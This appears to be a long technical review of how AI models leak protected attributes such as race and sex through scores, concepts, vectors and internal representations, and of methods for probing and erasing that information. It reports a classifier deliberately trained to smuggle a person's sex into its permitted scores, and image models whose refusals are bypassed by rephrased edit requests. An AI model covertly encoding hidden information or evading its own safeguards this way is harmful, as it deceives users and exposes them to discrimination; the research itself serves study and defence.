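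An observer who already knows something about the person needs fewer answers. Three would be enough if the observer knew that the person was one of a company's 1,000 employees.

A reply can carry much more information if the system reports probabilities instead of only a label. Suppose the system gives a probability for each of the ten labels, in whole percentages that add up to 100. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to fill in those ten numbers, so a single reply can carry about 42 bits, which is more than enough to identify anyone on Earth.

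These figures are upper limits. They can rule out a leak, but they can't show that one is happening, because a real system may reveal far less. Ten labels identify everybody only if each person gets a different sequence, and software that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene would give millions of people the same one. The labels may also carry information about something other than the hidden trait. A gender label can carry up to one bit, but in Song and Shmatikov's face collection the correct label gives only about a thousandth of a bit about race, judging by the weak correlation between the two.

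### A smile detector that also reports sex

A dishonest developer can deliberately design a classifier to leak hidden information through its permitted output. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) considers a user who runs a company's classifier on her own phone and sends back only the score. For example, an insurer might analyse a video of a customer's face this way and receive only a probability of fraud. The paper calls a classifier honest if it is accurate at its declared task, and curious if its scores also let the company work out a sensitive attribute.

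The trick works because a score contains more information than a label. Scores of 95% and 75% both mean "smiling", so a developer can train the classifier to give scores further from 50% for one sex than for the other, and the user still sees a working smile detector. The company can tell whether the person is smiling by whether the score is above or below 50%, and tell their sex by how far it is from 50%.

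The researchers tested this on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Someone who always guessed the more common sex would be right about 67% of the time.

| Smile detector | Accuracy on smiling | Accuracy on sex, from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.15% | 68.20% |
| Trained to encode sex in its probabilities | 91.65% | 94.20% |
| Trained to encode sex in its raw scores, before softmax | 92.36% | 97.21% |

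A network trained openly to recognise sex reached 97.67%, so the best of the curious detectors was almost as accurate while hiding its second task. Attributes that are harder to see are also harder to leak through the permitted answers. For wavy hair, the method in the table's second row raised accuracy from about 58% to 72%.

The ordinary detector's result supports restricting only outputs, since its score revealed almost nothing about sex beyond the base rate. In another test, an ordinary gender classifier's score predicted whether someone was white no better than guessing, although Song and Shmatikov could decode race from the representations of a similar network. Deliberately training the classifier to encode race in its score raised the AUC for race to 0.89 and lowered the AUC for gender from 0.97 to 0.94. A single score therefore seems fairly safe if the developer is honest.

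Users can't easily check whether a classifier is "curious", meaning that its scores secretly encode an attribute it isn't supposed to report. Curious classifiers tend to give less confident scores, but a developer can train much of that difference away. A tester would also need photographs labelled with the hidden attribute, but wouldn't know which attribute that is. Other people's models can pick up the behaviour too, and whoever trains them may not know it. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate a curious classifier's probabilities on unlabelled photographs, and the smaller network's scores revealed sex with 91.62% accuracy.

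### What a bare label leaves

If the company receives only "smiling" or "not smiling", it can't see the distance from 50% or recover the information stored in it. Malekzadeh and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the method in the table's second row works.

A developer could still hide sex in the label by making deliberate mistakes, but the label would then be less accurate about smiling. Suppose that smiling and sex are unrelated, that each splits the photographs in half, and that "smiling" is also a code for "man". One label can be right about both facts for smiling men and unsmiling women, who make up half of all cases, but about only one for everyone else. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most 150%, so a label that is right about smiles 92% of the time can be right about sex at most 58% of the time. A longer list of labels can hide more information, because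 there is more than one wrong label to give and the choice among them can also serve as a code.

### Approved concepts that carry more than their names

Scores can also pick up extra information without anybody planning it. The best evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that must pass everything through a list of approved concepts. A model for identifying birds might first estimate whether the picture shows features such as black wings or a curved beak, then predict the species from those estimates alone. This is meant to let people see why the model chose a species and correct it when it misjudges a concept. In effect, the designers put an output restriction halfway through the network.

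Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training each number to predict its listed concept doesn't stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the whole picture. Suppose the estimate for "black wings" is 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. Both values mean yes, but the next layer can use the difference to distinguish the species. If the two halves of the model train together, such a difference lowers the error on species, so training reinforces it. Researchers call this concept leakage.

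Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information. A learned concept Ĉ leaks information about the final answer Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of the concept. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so the number for grade may come to include clues about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a case closer to discrimination, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it to predict "male".

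*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer meant anything, and retraining several models to recognise 100 kinds of object. A model that relied on the meaning of its concepts could then only guess, with 1% accuracy. A model that passed on yes-or-no concepts did fall to 1%, but a "label-free" design, which takes its concepts from a separate image-and-text model and passes them on as continuous numbers, still scored 65.3%, about the same as with meaningful concepts. Correcting concepts by hand also suggested leakage in the label-free model. Setting 50 concepts to their true values lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the yes-or-no model improved from 62.0% to 64.0%.

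Leakage scores can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more each predicted concept revealed about the answer than the concept's true value did. A standard model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimates can also vary with the predictor used to make them.

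Yes-or-no concepts block this kind of leak with only a small loss of accuracy if the list of concepts is good. In Park's tests on three standard image collections, they lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points compared with probabilities. The loss is much larger with a poor list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 extra unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary, and that it is benign if people can still correct the concepts.

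That is reasonable if the goal is to partially explain an accurate model, but it doesn't help someone who wants the list to keep race out, because 500 unlabelled numbers could easily encode race. None of these experiments measured race, but they show that approved concepts can carry unapproved information that helps with the task. In lending or hiring, that information may include a protected attribute.

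### Vectors from hospital notes

Some systems routinely share representations. For example, a program that summarises documents may store the representations, or vectors, it computed from each document so that other software can search or monitor the collection. People who can see the vectors may not be allowed to see the documents.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with hospital records in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise a patient's stay and examined two vectors it computes before writing: the representation of the prompt's last token and the average representation over all the prompt's tokens. They then used probes to predict, from each vector, which of five racial categories the hospital had recorded. The categories were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Without a defence, linear probes were right about 23% of the time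 on the last-token vector and 32% on the average.

The researchers' defence was to apply gradient reversal, the adversarial method that Stadler and colleagues had used on faces, to the last-token vector. This reduced the accuracy of two kinds of probe to 20.3% and 20.6%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and the summaries were almost as good as before. But a linear probe on the average vector was still right about 32% of the time. When they applied the defence to the average instead, the best version only reduced accuracy to 30.8%. Training for 2,000 steps instead of 1,200 didn't help either, and accuracy on the last-token vector rose back to almost 23%.

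The summaries, which are the permitted answers here, revealed about as much as the average vector. A separate model predicted the recorded race from them 29.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for summaries written without the defence and 29.8% for those written by the hospital's own staff. Most of this therefore looks like fundamental leakage. Telling the summarising model to be neutral about demographics backfired slightly, since 46% of the resulting summaries contained words such as "race" or "racial identity", mostly because the model echoed the instruction.

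A predictor that is right 30% of the time gives little information about any one patient. But a hospital can test one vector, find nothing, and then share another vector from the same model that reveals more.

### Refusing to guess but agreeing to draw

Vectors and summaries can carry far more information than a label, and pictures can carry even more. Refusing some requests doesn't limit how much information a model's other answers can carry. The model may also refuse a question asked one way but answer it when asked another way.

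*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested two image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, on AI-generated faces. Both consistently refused to say whether the person pictured was gay or straight. They refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

The researchers then took 1,002 faces and asked the models to make each person look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and gay or straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's model still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five tries, depending on the source of the faces, and it refused more often when the request said "gay". It sometimes refused a request and then carried out an identical one.

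Agreeing to the edits may have been harmful because the "gay" and "straight" versions looked different. Classifiers trained to tell the two sets apart were right 83% to 88% of the time, but did no better than chance at separating two halves of the same set. Skin and hair mattered most, and hair mattered especially for faces that looked female. The stereotypes also carried over into text. When the models described the edited faces as characters in a novel, without being told what the edit had been, they more often gave the "gay" faces jobs in fashion or theatre.

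This shows that the models associate sexual orientation with a certain look, not that they can tell who is gay. It also shows that their refusals stop them from stating the association but not from showing it in images. The same was true of criminality. The models carried out more than 97% of requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record, and classifiers could usually tell the two kinds of image apart.

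An auditor who counted refusals of the direct question, as OpenAI did for naming people in photographs, would have rated both models very highly. A rule against treating sexual orientation as visible would also have to cover edits, descriptions and comparisons, and someone would have to anticipate each of these. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may refuse more consistently.

### The price of closing the gaps

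Releasing only the top label is the most effective remedy for a classifier, but it makes the classifier less useful to honest users. A bank that sees "approve" without a probability can't identify borderline cases to send to a human. Malekzadeh and colleagues note that probabilities also let a customer combine the results of several services.

Rounding preserves some of that usefulness but protects less. Rounding every score to the nearest 10% would remove an accidental difference between 0.91 and 0.94, but a curious smile detector could still reveal a person's sex by reporting 95% confidence for one sex and 75% for the other. As long as each label can have two confidence levels, a dishonest developer can use them to encode one yes-or-no fact.

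Random noise has to be large to hide a gap of 20 points. If the phone added noise with a standard deviation of 20 points to each score, the company could still tell 95% from 75% correctly about 69% of the time. The same noise would push a score of 60% below 50%, changing the label, about 31% of the time. If each request gets fresh noise, the company could average sixteen scores for the same photograph and raise its accuracy from 69% to about 98%. Malekzadeh and colleagues conclude that users can't simply add noise to every model they use, because the answers would become too unreliable.

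A limit on the number of questions restricts averaging across answers and caps the total number of bits revealed. Nine answers from a ten-label list can form only a billion sequences, so at best they narrow eight billion people down to groups of about eight. A bare label that identifies a person's sex correctly 58% of the time reveals little on its own, but a majority vote over 101 photographs of the same person would be right about 95% of the time if the errors were independent. The limit would have to apply to each person photographed rather than each customer, because customers could pool their answers. It would also rule out ordinary uses such as sorting several thousand family pictures.

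Rounding scores and releasing only the top label suit systems that answer with labels or scores. Neither can be usefully applied to open-ended outputs such as a discharge summary or an edited face. For these, developers have to test each kind of request and each thing the system shares, and a model that passes one test may still fail another.

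## Does the presence of information mean that the model uses it?

A probe can recover race from a hospital's or a bank's model without showing whether the model's diagnoses or loan decisions depend on race. People who want to remove information from inside models often treat a successful probe as a warning sign of discrimination. Those who would restrict only outputs or uses reply that a model doesn't discriminate by holding information it doesn't use. Researchers have tried to find out whether models use such information by checking what probes measure, and by changing a model's representations to see whether its answers change.

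### What a successful probe may have found

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn to do the task itself. For example, if a language model's representations encode only which word is at each position, a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "sing" is a verb. It will then label parts of speech accurately even though the model has computed nothing about grammar.

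Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs, and it would keep that tag in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as

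accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 numbers scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the larger one could learn almost any set of tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 numbers raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real tags.

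Pimentel and colleagues object that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe is responsible for learning random tags.

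*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to check that probes on two current language models were not just detecting each representation's position in a chain of reasoning. Someone probing for race in loan applications could similarly give each applicant's name a random label. If the probe learned those labels as easily as it learned race, it would probably be memorising names.

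Even a highly selective probe may be detecting only something correlated with race. In the lending example with two districts, a probe can identify an applicant's group 80% of the time even if the model stores only the applicant's district. The model's decisions may still depend on the district, which would be a problem for other reasons, but the probe can't show whether they do.

### Removing the information and watching the answers

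In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a more direct test, which was to remove a property from a model's representations and check whether the model got worse at its task. They studied BERT, using its last-layer representations to predict the word at each position in a sentence. To remove a grammatical property, they used iterative nullspace projection, which deletes one direction after another.

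Deleting anything from a representation can damage it, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another check, they restored the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovered, the removal had probably destroyed little else that mattered.

The table gives accuracies in percent for four of the six properties tested. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

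| Property | Most common label | Probe | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT relied on part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe could also find the start and end of phrases, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt the predictions, though six is a small sample.

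The result for phrases depended on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. A finding that a model doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

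The method works poorly when a property takes up most of the representation. Removing information about the grammatical relations between words meant deleting 738 directions, which cut BERT's accuracy to 7%. But deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to losing the grammatical information.

### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

In the Bank of England mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann looked for hidden use of race in a model whose answers showed no bias. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications, identical within each pair except for the name, and the model had to answer "A" (approve) or "B" (deny). They used 15 names typical of Black Americans and 15 typical of White Americans. Each application also included a credit score, an income, a loan amount, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and a county.

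The model approved about 27% of the applications in each group. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. A gap this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.83), and the true gap for applications like these is unlikely to be larger than about three quarters of a percentage point. The model was about equally confident for both groups. It wasn't answering at random, since it approved applicants with high credit scores more often.

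Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' representations grew until the second-to-last layer. To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers used steering. At one layer at a time, they replaced the representation h with

h + αμ,

where μ is the average difference at that layer (Black names minus White names) and α is the strength of the push, up to 40.

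They tried this on a random sample of 100 pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applicants with White names. Pushing these 32 towards the Black average at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same push had little effect in early or late layers.

The late layers were puzzling because the difference was largest there. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, where a strength of 10 was enough to turn all 32 approvals into denials. They conclude that the late difference is still relevant to decisions and that the late layers have learned not to use it. The lower strength is less impressive than it sounds, because the difference at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, and adding 10 times the longer difference may be a larger change than adding 40 times the shorter one.

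The equal approval rates also proved fragile when the researchers tried to disrupt them. The researchers argue that auditing a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is safe to use for such decisions.

### Forty times the effect of a name

A strength of 40 adds 40 times the average difference that a change of name makes. Since that difference is about 1% of the size of the representation, the added change is about 40% as large as the representation. No real application would produce a change close to that size. The experiment shows that the model's later layers can respond to this direction, but not that they respond to a change as small as the one a real name makes.

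Replacing a White name with a Black one changes the representations, on average, by exactly μ at every layer, so the 1,500 pairs had already tested the effect of a change of that size. The replacements changed 22 decisions, about equally in both directions.

Suppose the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, and a push of 40 is just enough to overturn an approval where the logit for "A" is 4 higher than the logit for "B". A push of 1 would then narrow that gap by 0.1, so it would overturn only approvals that were already extremely close. The real effect of a push of 1 may be even smaller, because a strong push may take the representation so far outside its usual range in training that the later layers behave abnormally.

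Strong steering can still reveal a risk. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, small changes to the prompt made gaps between groups appear and disappear, so a model that passes under one prompt may fail under another. But those tests gave better evidence that the models were using race than the mortgage experiment did. Gaps that appeared with realistic prompts shrank when the researchers removed the race direction, which took away information already in the model, while the mortgage experiment added far more of it than any applicant could.

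### Is the difference about race?

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it overturned far fewer approvals, so it is unlikely that just any change of name would have given the same result. Averaging many pairs tends to cancel out random differences between names while preserving a consistent difference between two groups of names.

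The placebo leaves two doubts. If the researchers used the same steering formula, the smaller difference also gave a weaker push at every strength, so the test doesn't show what an equally strong push in an unrelated direction would have done. Names typical of Black and White Americans may also differ in other ways, such as how common they are or what social class they suggest, and the model could be responding to one of these.

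The effect worked mostly one way. Pushing the model's representations of Black applicants it had denied towards the White average rarely produced approvals. The push also had much less effect when the researchers reversed both the group and the direction. This counts against the explanation that the model falls back on denial whenever its representations are disturbed, which would turn approvals into denials and leave denials unchanged. The researchers see the asymmetry as a bias that tests of outputs can't detect.

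The pattern was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, which also approved both groups equally often. Steering was most effective on applicants with Black names, and it worked best in later layers instead of the middle ones. If both models had learned the same prejudice from similar text, the effects would probably point the same way. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that models differ in how they suppress the information. The effect of very strong steering may also depend on chance details of each model's training.

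A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave no reliable result. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model would more often have written something else. The mask would still force it to answer "A" or "B", but that answer would be weak evidence of how the model judges an applicant.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for a recognisable representation of race. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a representation as a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers searched four layers of Gemma for features that differed between the paired applications, but the ones they found had no clear connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. The claim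 that the difference represents race therefore depends mainly on the placebo test.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to show that adding such differences at important layers doesn't systematically change decisions. The rule would need to limit the size of the added differences. Otherwise, a model that treats real applicants equally could fail because the test put it in an internal state that no applicant could produce.

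### Removing gender made recommendations differ more

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair on the Surface?* that removal has its own problems. They tested language models that recommend films, books and games. Each prompt listed up to 20 things a person had liked and asked for ten recommendations. Two versions of the prompt differed only in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

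They measured the output shift by comparing the two lists of recommendations. This shift is 0 if the lists are identical and grows as they diverge, and differences near the top count most. They measured the internal shift from the angle between the two representations, averaged over four layers.

They then removed the gender direction (the average difference between the representations for women and men) from the five layers where it was clearest, and measured the effect in three cases.

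| Model and items | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 | 0.00014 | 0.359 | 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 | 0.00092 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 | 0.00194 | 0.381 | 0.588 |

In every case, the representations for women and men became more alike while the recommendations became more different, so someone who checked only the representations would have thought the edit had worked.

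Lu and colleagues suggest that removing the direction destabilizes how the model generates recommendations. That seems likely, because the edit sets the position along the gender direction to zero. Karvonen and Marks avoided this because it left some models unable to give valid answers. If the edited models were unstable, an irrelevant detail might also change their recommendations a lot. Removing random directions, as in the BERT study, would help show whether the problem was specific to gender. Some gender information may also have survived in layers the researchers did not edit.

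The experiment therefore leaves open whether the gender direction had been making the recommendations fairer. It shows that a smaller internal difference doesn't guarantee more equal treatment, and that the "remove it and watch" test can mislead if the removal disrupts the model.

Before any edit, the size of the internal shift poorly predicted the size of the output shift. For each combination of items and attribute, Lu and colleagues checked whether the users with the largest internal shifts also had the largest output shifts. The correlation, averaged over six models, was between 0.04 and 0.22. The size of the internal shift also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For gender in one Llama model, it was 0.0398 when they averaged over the words that stated the user's gender, and about 870 times smaller when they averaged over the whole prompt.

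### The dispute over chest X-rays

The best evidence on whether encoding leads to unequal treatment comes from chest X-rays, where networks can recognise a patient's race. Researchers already knew that some models trained to detect disease missed illness more often in Black patients. When they found that race could also be decoded from such models, many worried that the models were using it as a shortcut.

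In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) concluded that a successful probe is necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a model uses race. They trained probes to predict race from the representations of four networks and tested them on the CheXpert dataset. For recognising Black patients, the AUC was 0.78 with a disease model trained on everyone and 0.79 with one trained only on White patients. It was also 0.78 with a network trained on ordinary photographs, which wasn't trained on X-rays and so can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67.

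Glocker and colleagues then checked whether unequal errors came from the models or from differences between the patient groups. Black patients in the data were younger on average and had different rates of disease. The disease model wrongly labelled 23% of ill Black patients as having "no finding", compared with 20% of ill White patients. This gap disappeared when they drew new test sets with balanced groups and similar ages and disease rates. A gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which the model detected in 72% of Black patients who had it and 78% of White patients who had it.

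They also plotted the representations to see whether race varied in the same direction as disease. They saw no obvious pattern, although statistical tests suggested some association between race and the model's scores for pleural effusion. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason for concern. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on one hospital's X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe could predict a demographic attribute, and how much more often the network missed illness in one group than in another. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was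 0.82 for age when the task was to identify scans with no disease, 0.71 for race when it was to detect pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung.

How much a network encoded about an attribute also helped to predict its gaps at other hospitals. A network with small gaps at its original hospital did not reliably have small gaps at others. Across 42 combinations of outside data, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least about the attribute gave smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the six training methods, adversarial training to remove the attribute gave the smallest gaps.

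Yang and colleagues accept that a model may encode an attribute without using it, but they still interpret the correlation as evidence of shortcuts. A correlation can't support that interpretation, because a training method that reduces encoding also changes many other things about a network, and some of those changes may reduce the gap. The two studies are compatible, since a strong probe result may be a useful warning when comparing thousands of networks and still be inconclusive about any one of them.

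### Unequal errors without a race signal

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues separately measured whether networks encoded patient characteristics, whether detection of findings depended on them, and whether performance differed between patient groups. They used 230,697 X-rays from one hospital and six ready-made networks that had not been trained on them. They removed the part of each representation that a linear formula could predict from a characteristic, then retrained a linear classifier to detect each of ten findings. Any fall in the classifier's AUC measured how far detection depended on that characteristic.

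| Attribute | AUC of probe | Fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode but had almost no effect on detection, while heart failure was harder to decode and had the largest effect. The best predictor of how much detection depended on an attribute was how strongly that attribute was associated with the finding in patients' records. This association alone explained about half of the variation in dependence across attributes, findings and networks. How easily a probe could decode the attribute explained very little more.

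The networks still performed unequally across racial groups. For a typical finding, the AUC differed by 0.071 between the groups with the best and worst results. Removing race from the representations reduced this gap only to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which are correlated with race, widened it to 0.079. Part of the gap may be noise from small groups, since the groups' AUCs were almost the same when averaged over findings.

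This is good evidence against the idea that a linear signal for race explains the unequal performance, but it is weaker evidence that the classifiers ignored race. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could learn to use substitutes. Their measure therefore shows whether a classifier needs the information, and a classifier may use information it doesn't need. The removal also left enough information for a small neural network to decode race from the edited representations with an AUC of 0.91. A more thorough, nonlinear removal gave the same ranking of attributes, with sex and race at the bottom, but it too left some demographic information behind. The underlying networks stayed unchanged throughout, but hospitals often adapt a network to their own scans, which could change what information it uses.

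Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) also found no simple link between how strongly a model encodes race and how unequal its results are. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, they built disease detectors on different layers of one network. The early layers encoded race most weakly, but the detectors built on them had the largest gaps between groups. This conflicts with the pattern Yang and colleagues found, although that study compared thousands of networks rather than layers of one. The gaps may arise because early layers are worse at representing disease, especially for some groups.

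The choice of cutoff could also explain unequal errors. A disease model gives each scan a score, and the hospital treats every score above a cutoff as positive. If everyone in one group scored 0.1 higher, the model would still rank patients within that group equally well, so its AUC for that group would not change. But more healthy people in the group would score above the cutoff and be false alarms. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found that, within a single hospital, chest X-ray models had different false alarm rates across racial groups at a shared cutoff but did not rank patients significantly better in one group than in another.

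A gap in false alarm rates between racial groups could arise whether or not a model uses race, so it doesn't settle whether the model does. A hospital could equalise the rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group, without changing the model's representations.

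## Can the information be removed completely, and what is lost?

Separate cutoffs can equalise false alarm rates, but to protect a patient who doesn't want strangers to learn her race from a stored representation, engineers have to remove the information itself. In the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, a small neural network could still recover race after linear erasure. Newer methods try to remove the information that linear erasure leaves behind, and tests of them show what else is lost.

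### Four points that defeat linear erasure

Suppose again that each person's representation is two numbers, x and y. The people in group 1 are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in group 0 are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same average, (0, 0), so the representation is already linearly guarded and LEACE would not move any point. A linear predictor trained in the usual way gives everyone the same score. But xy is 1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 0, so a predictor that multiplies the two numbers always identifies the group.

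(Linear guardedness limits average error, not accuracy. A line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four people correctly, but the usual training would not choose it.)

Real representations have the same gap. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the photographs used to fit the edit, a linear probe for the hidden attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, its average AUC was 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the network that produced the representations, and a small neural network's was 0.86 to 0.90.

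### Obliviator

One way to close the gap is to apply linear erasure to a longer list of features computed from each representation, including products such as xy. This protects only against predictors that are linear in those features. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) instead try to remove every kind of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute.

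They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares people in pairs. A function called a kernel gives each pair a similarity, which is 1 if their representations are identical and falls towards 0 as the representations move apart. A second kernel compares their attributes, for example giving 1 for the same group and 0 for different groups. With n people, the estimate is

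HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH),

where K and L are the tables of the two similarities and H subtracts averages. With a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

In the four-point example, points two units apart belong to different groups, while opposite corners belong to the same group. If the usual bell-shaped kernel gives points two units apart a similarity of a, HSIC is (1 − a)²/8, or about 0.05 when a = 0.37. HSIC is above zero for every a below 1, so it detects the dependence that the averages don't show.

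Obliviator reduces HSIC in rounds, each with two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network to transform the representations. The training penalises HSIC with the attribute and rewards HSIC with the original representation and, if available, the task label.
2. It finds functions of the result that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping but not with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

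Akbari and colleagues also tried a single round without the second step. Accuracy on gender fell at first but levelled off above chance, even with a deeper network.

After each round, they trained new probes and plotted task accuracy against attribute accuracy. They used biographies labelled by gender and profession, and two sets of tweets labelled by race. On representations from a BERT model adapted to each task, the best earlier method left the attribute probe's accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought it close to chance in every case, and kept more task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of removal.

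The loss in accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the attribute correlated with the task labels. In one test, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones while hiding race. In the most skewed data, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy in percent.

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before removal | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
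|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, hiding race lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by less than one point. In the most skewed data, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, to less than 8 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a skewed sample gives a misleading estimate of how race and the representation are related. An engineer who fits the edit on unrepresentative data could therefore remove information that has little to do with race in the wider population.

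### The least that complete removal can cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a limit on how much information can survive. If X is the original representation, A the attribute and Z an edited representation that is independent of A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the representation, in bits, that remains once the attribute is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that people in different groups never share one. Under these assumptions the representation determines the group, so H(X | A) = H(X) − H(A). The smallest possible loss is therefore the uncertainty about the attribute itself, which is at most one bit for two groups.

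Even if only one bit is lost, it may be the bit that the task needs. In the four-point example, the full representation carries two bits. An engineer can keep x and delete y, because each value of x occurs once in each group. This hides the group completely and keeps one bit, the most that the limit allows, but performance on a task that depends on y then falls to chance. The engineer could keep y instead, but keeping both would reveal the group.

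### Rebuilding the representation from two parts

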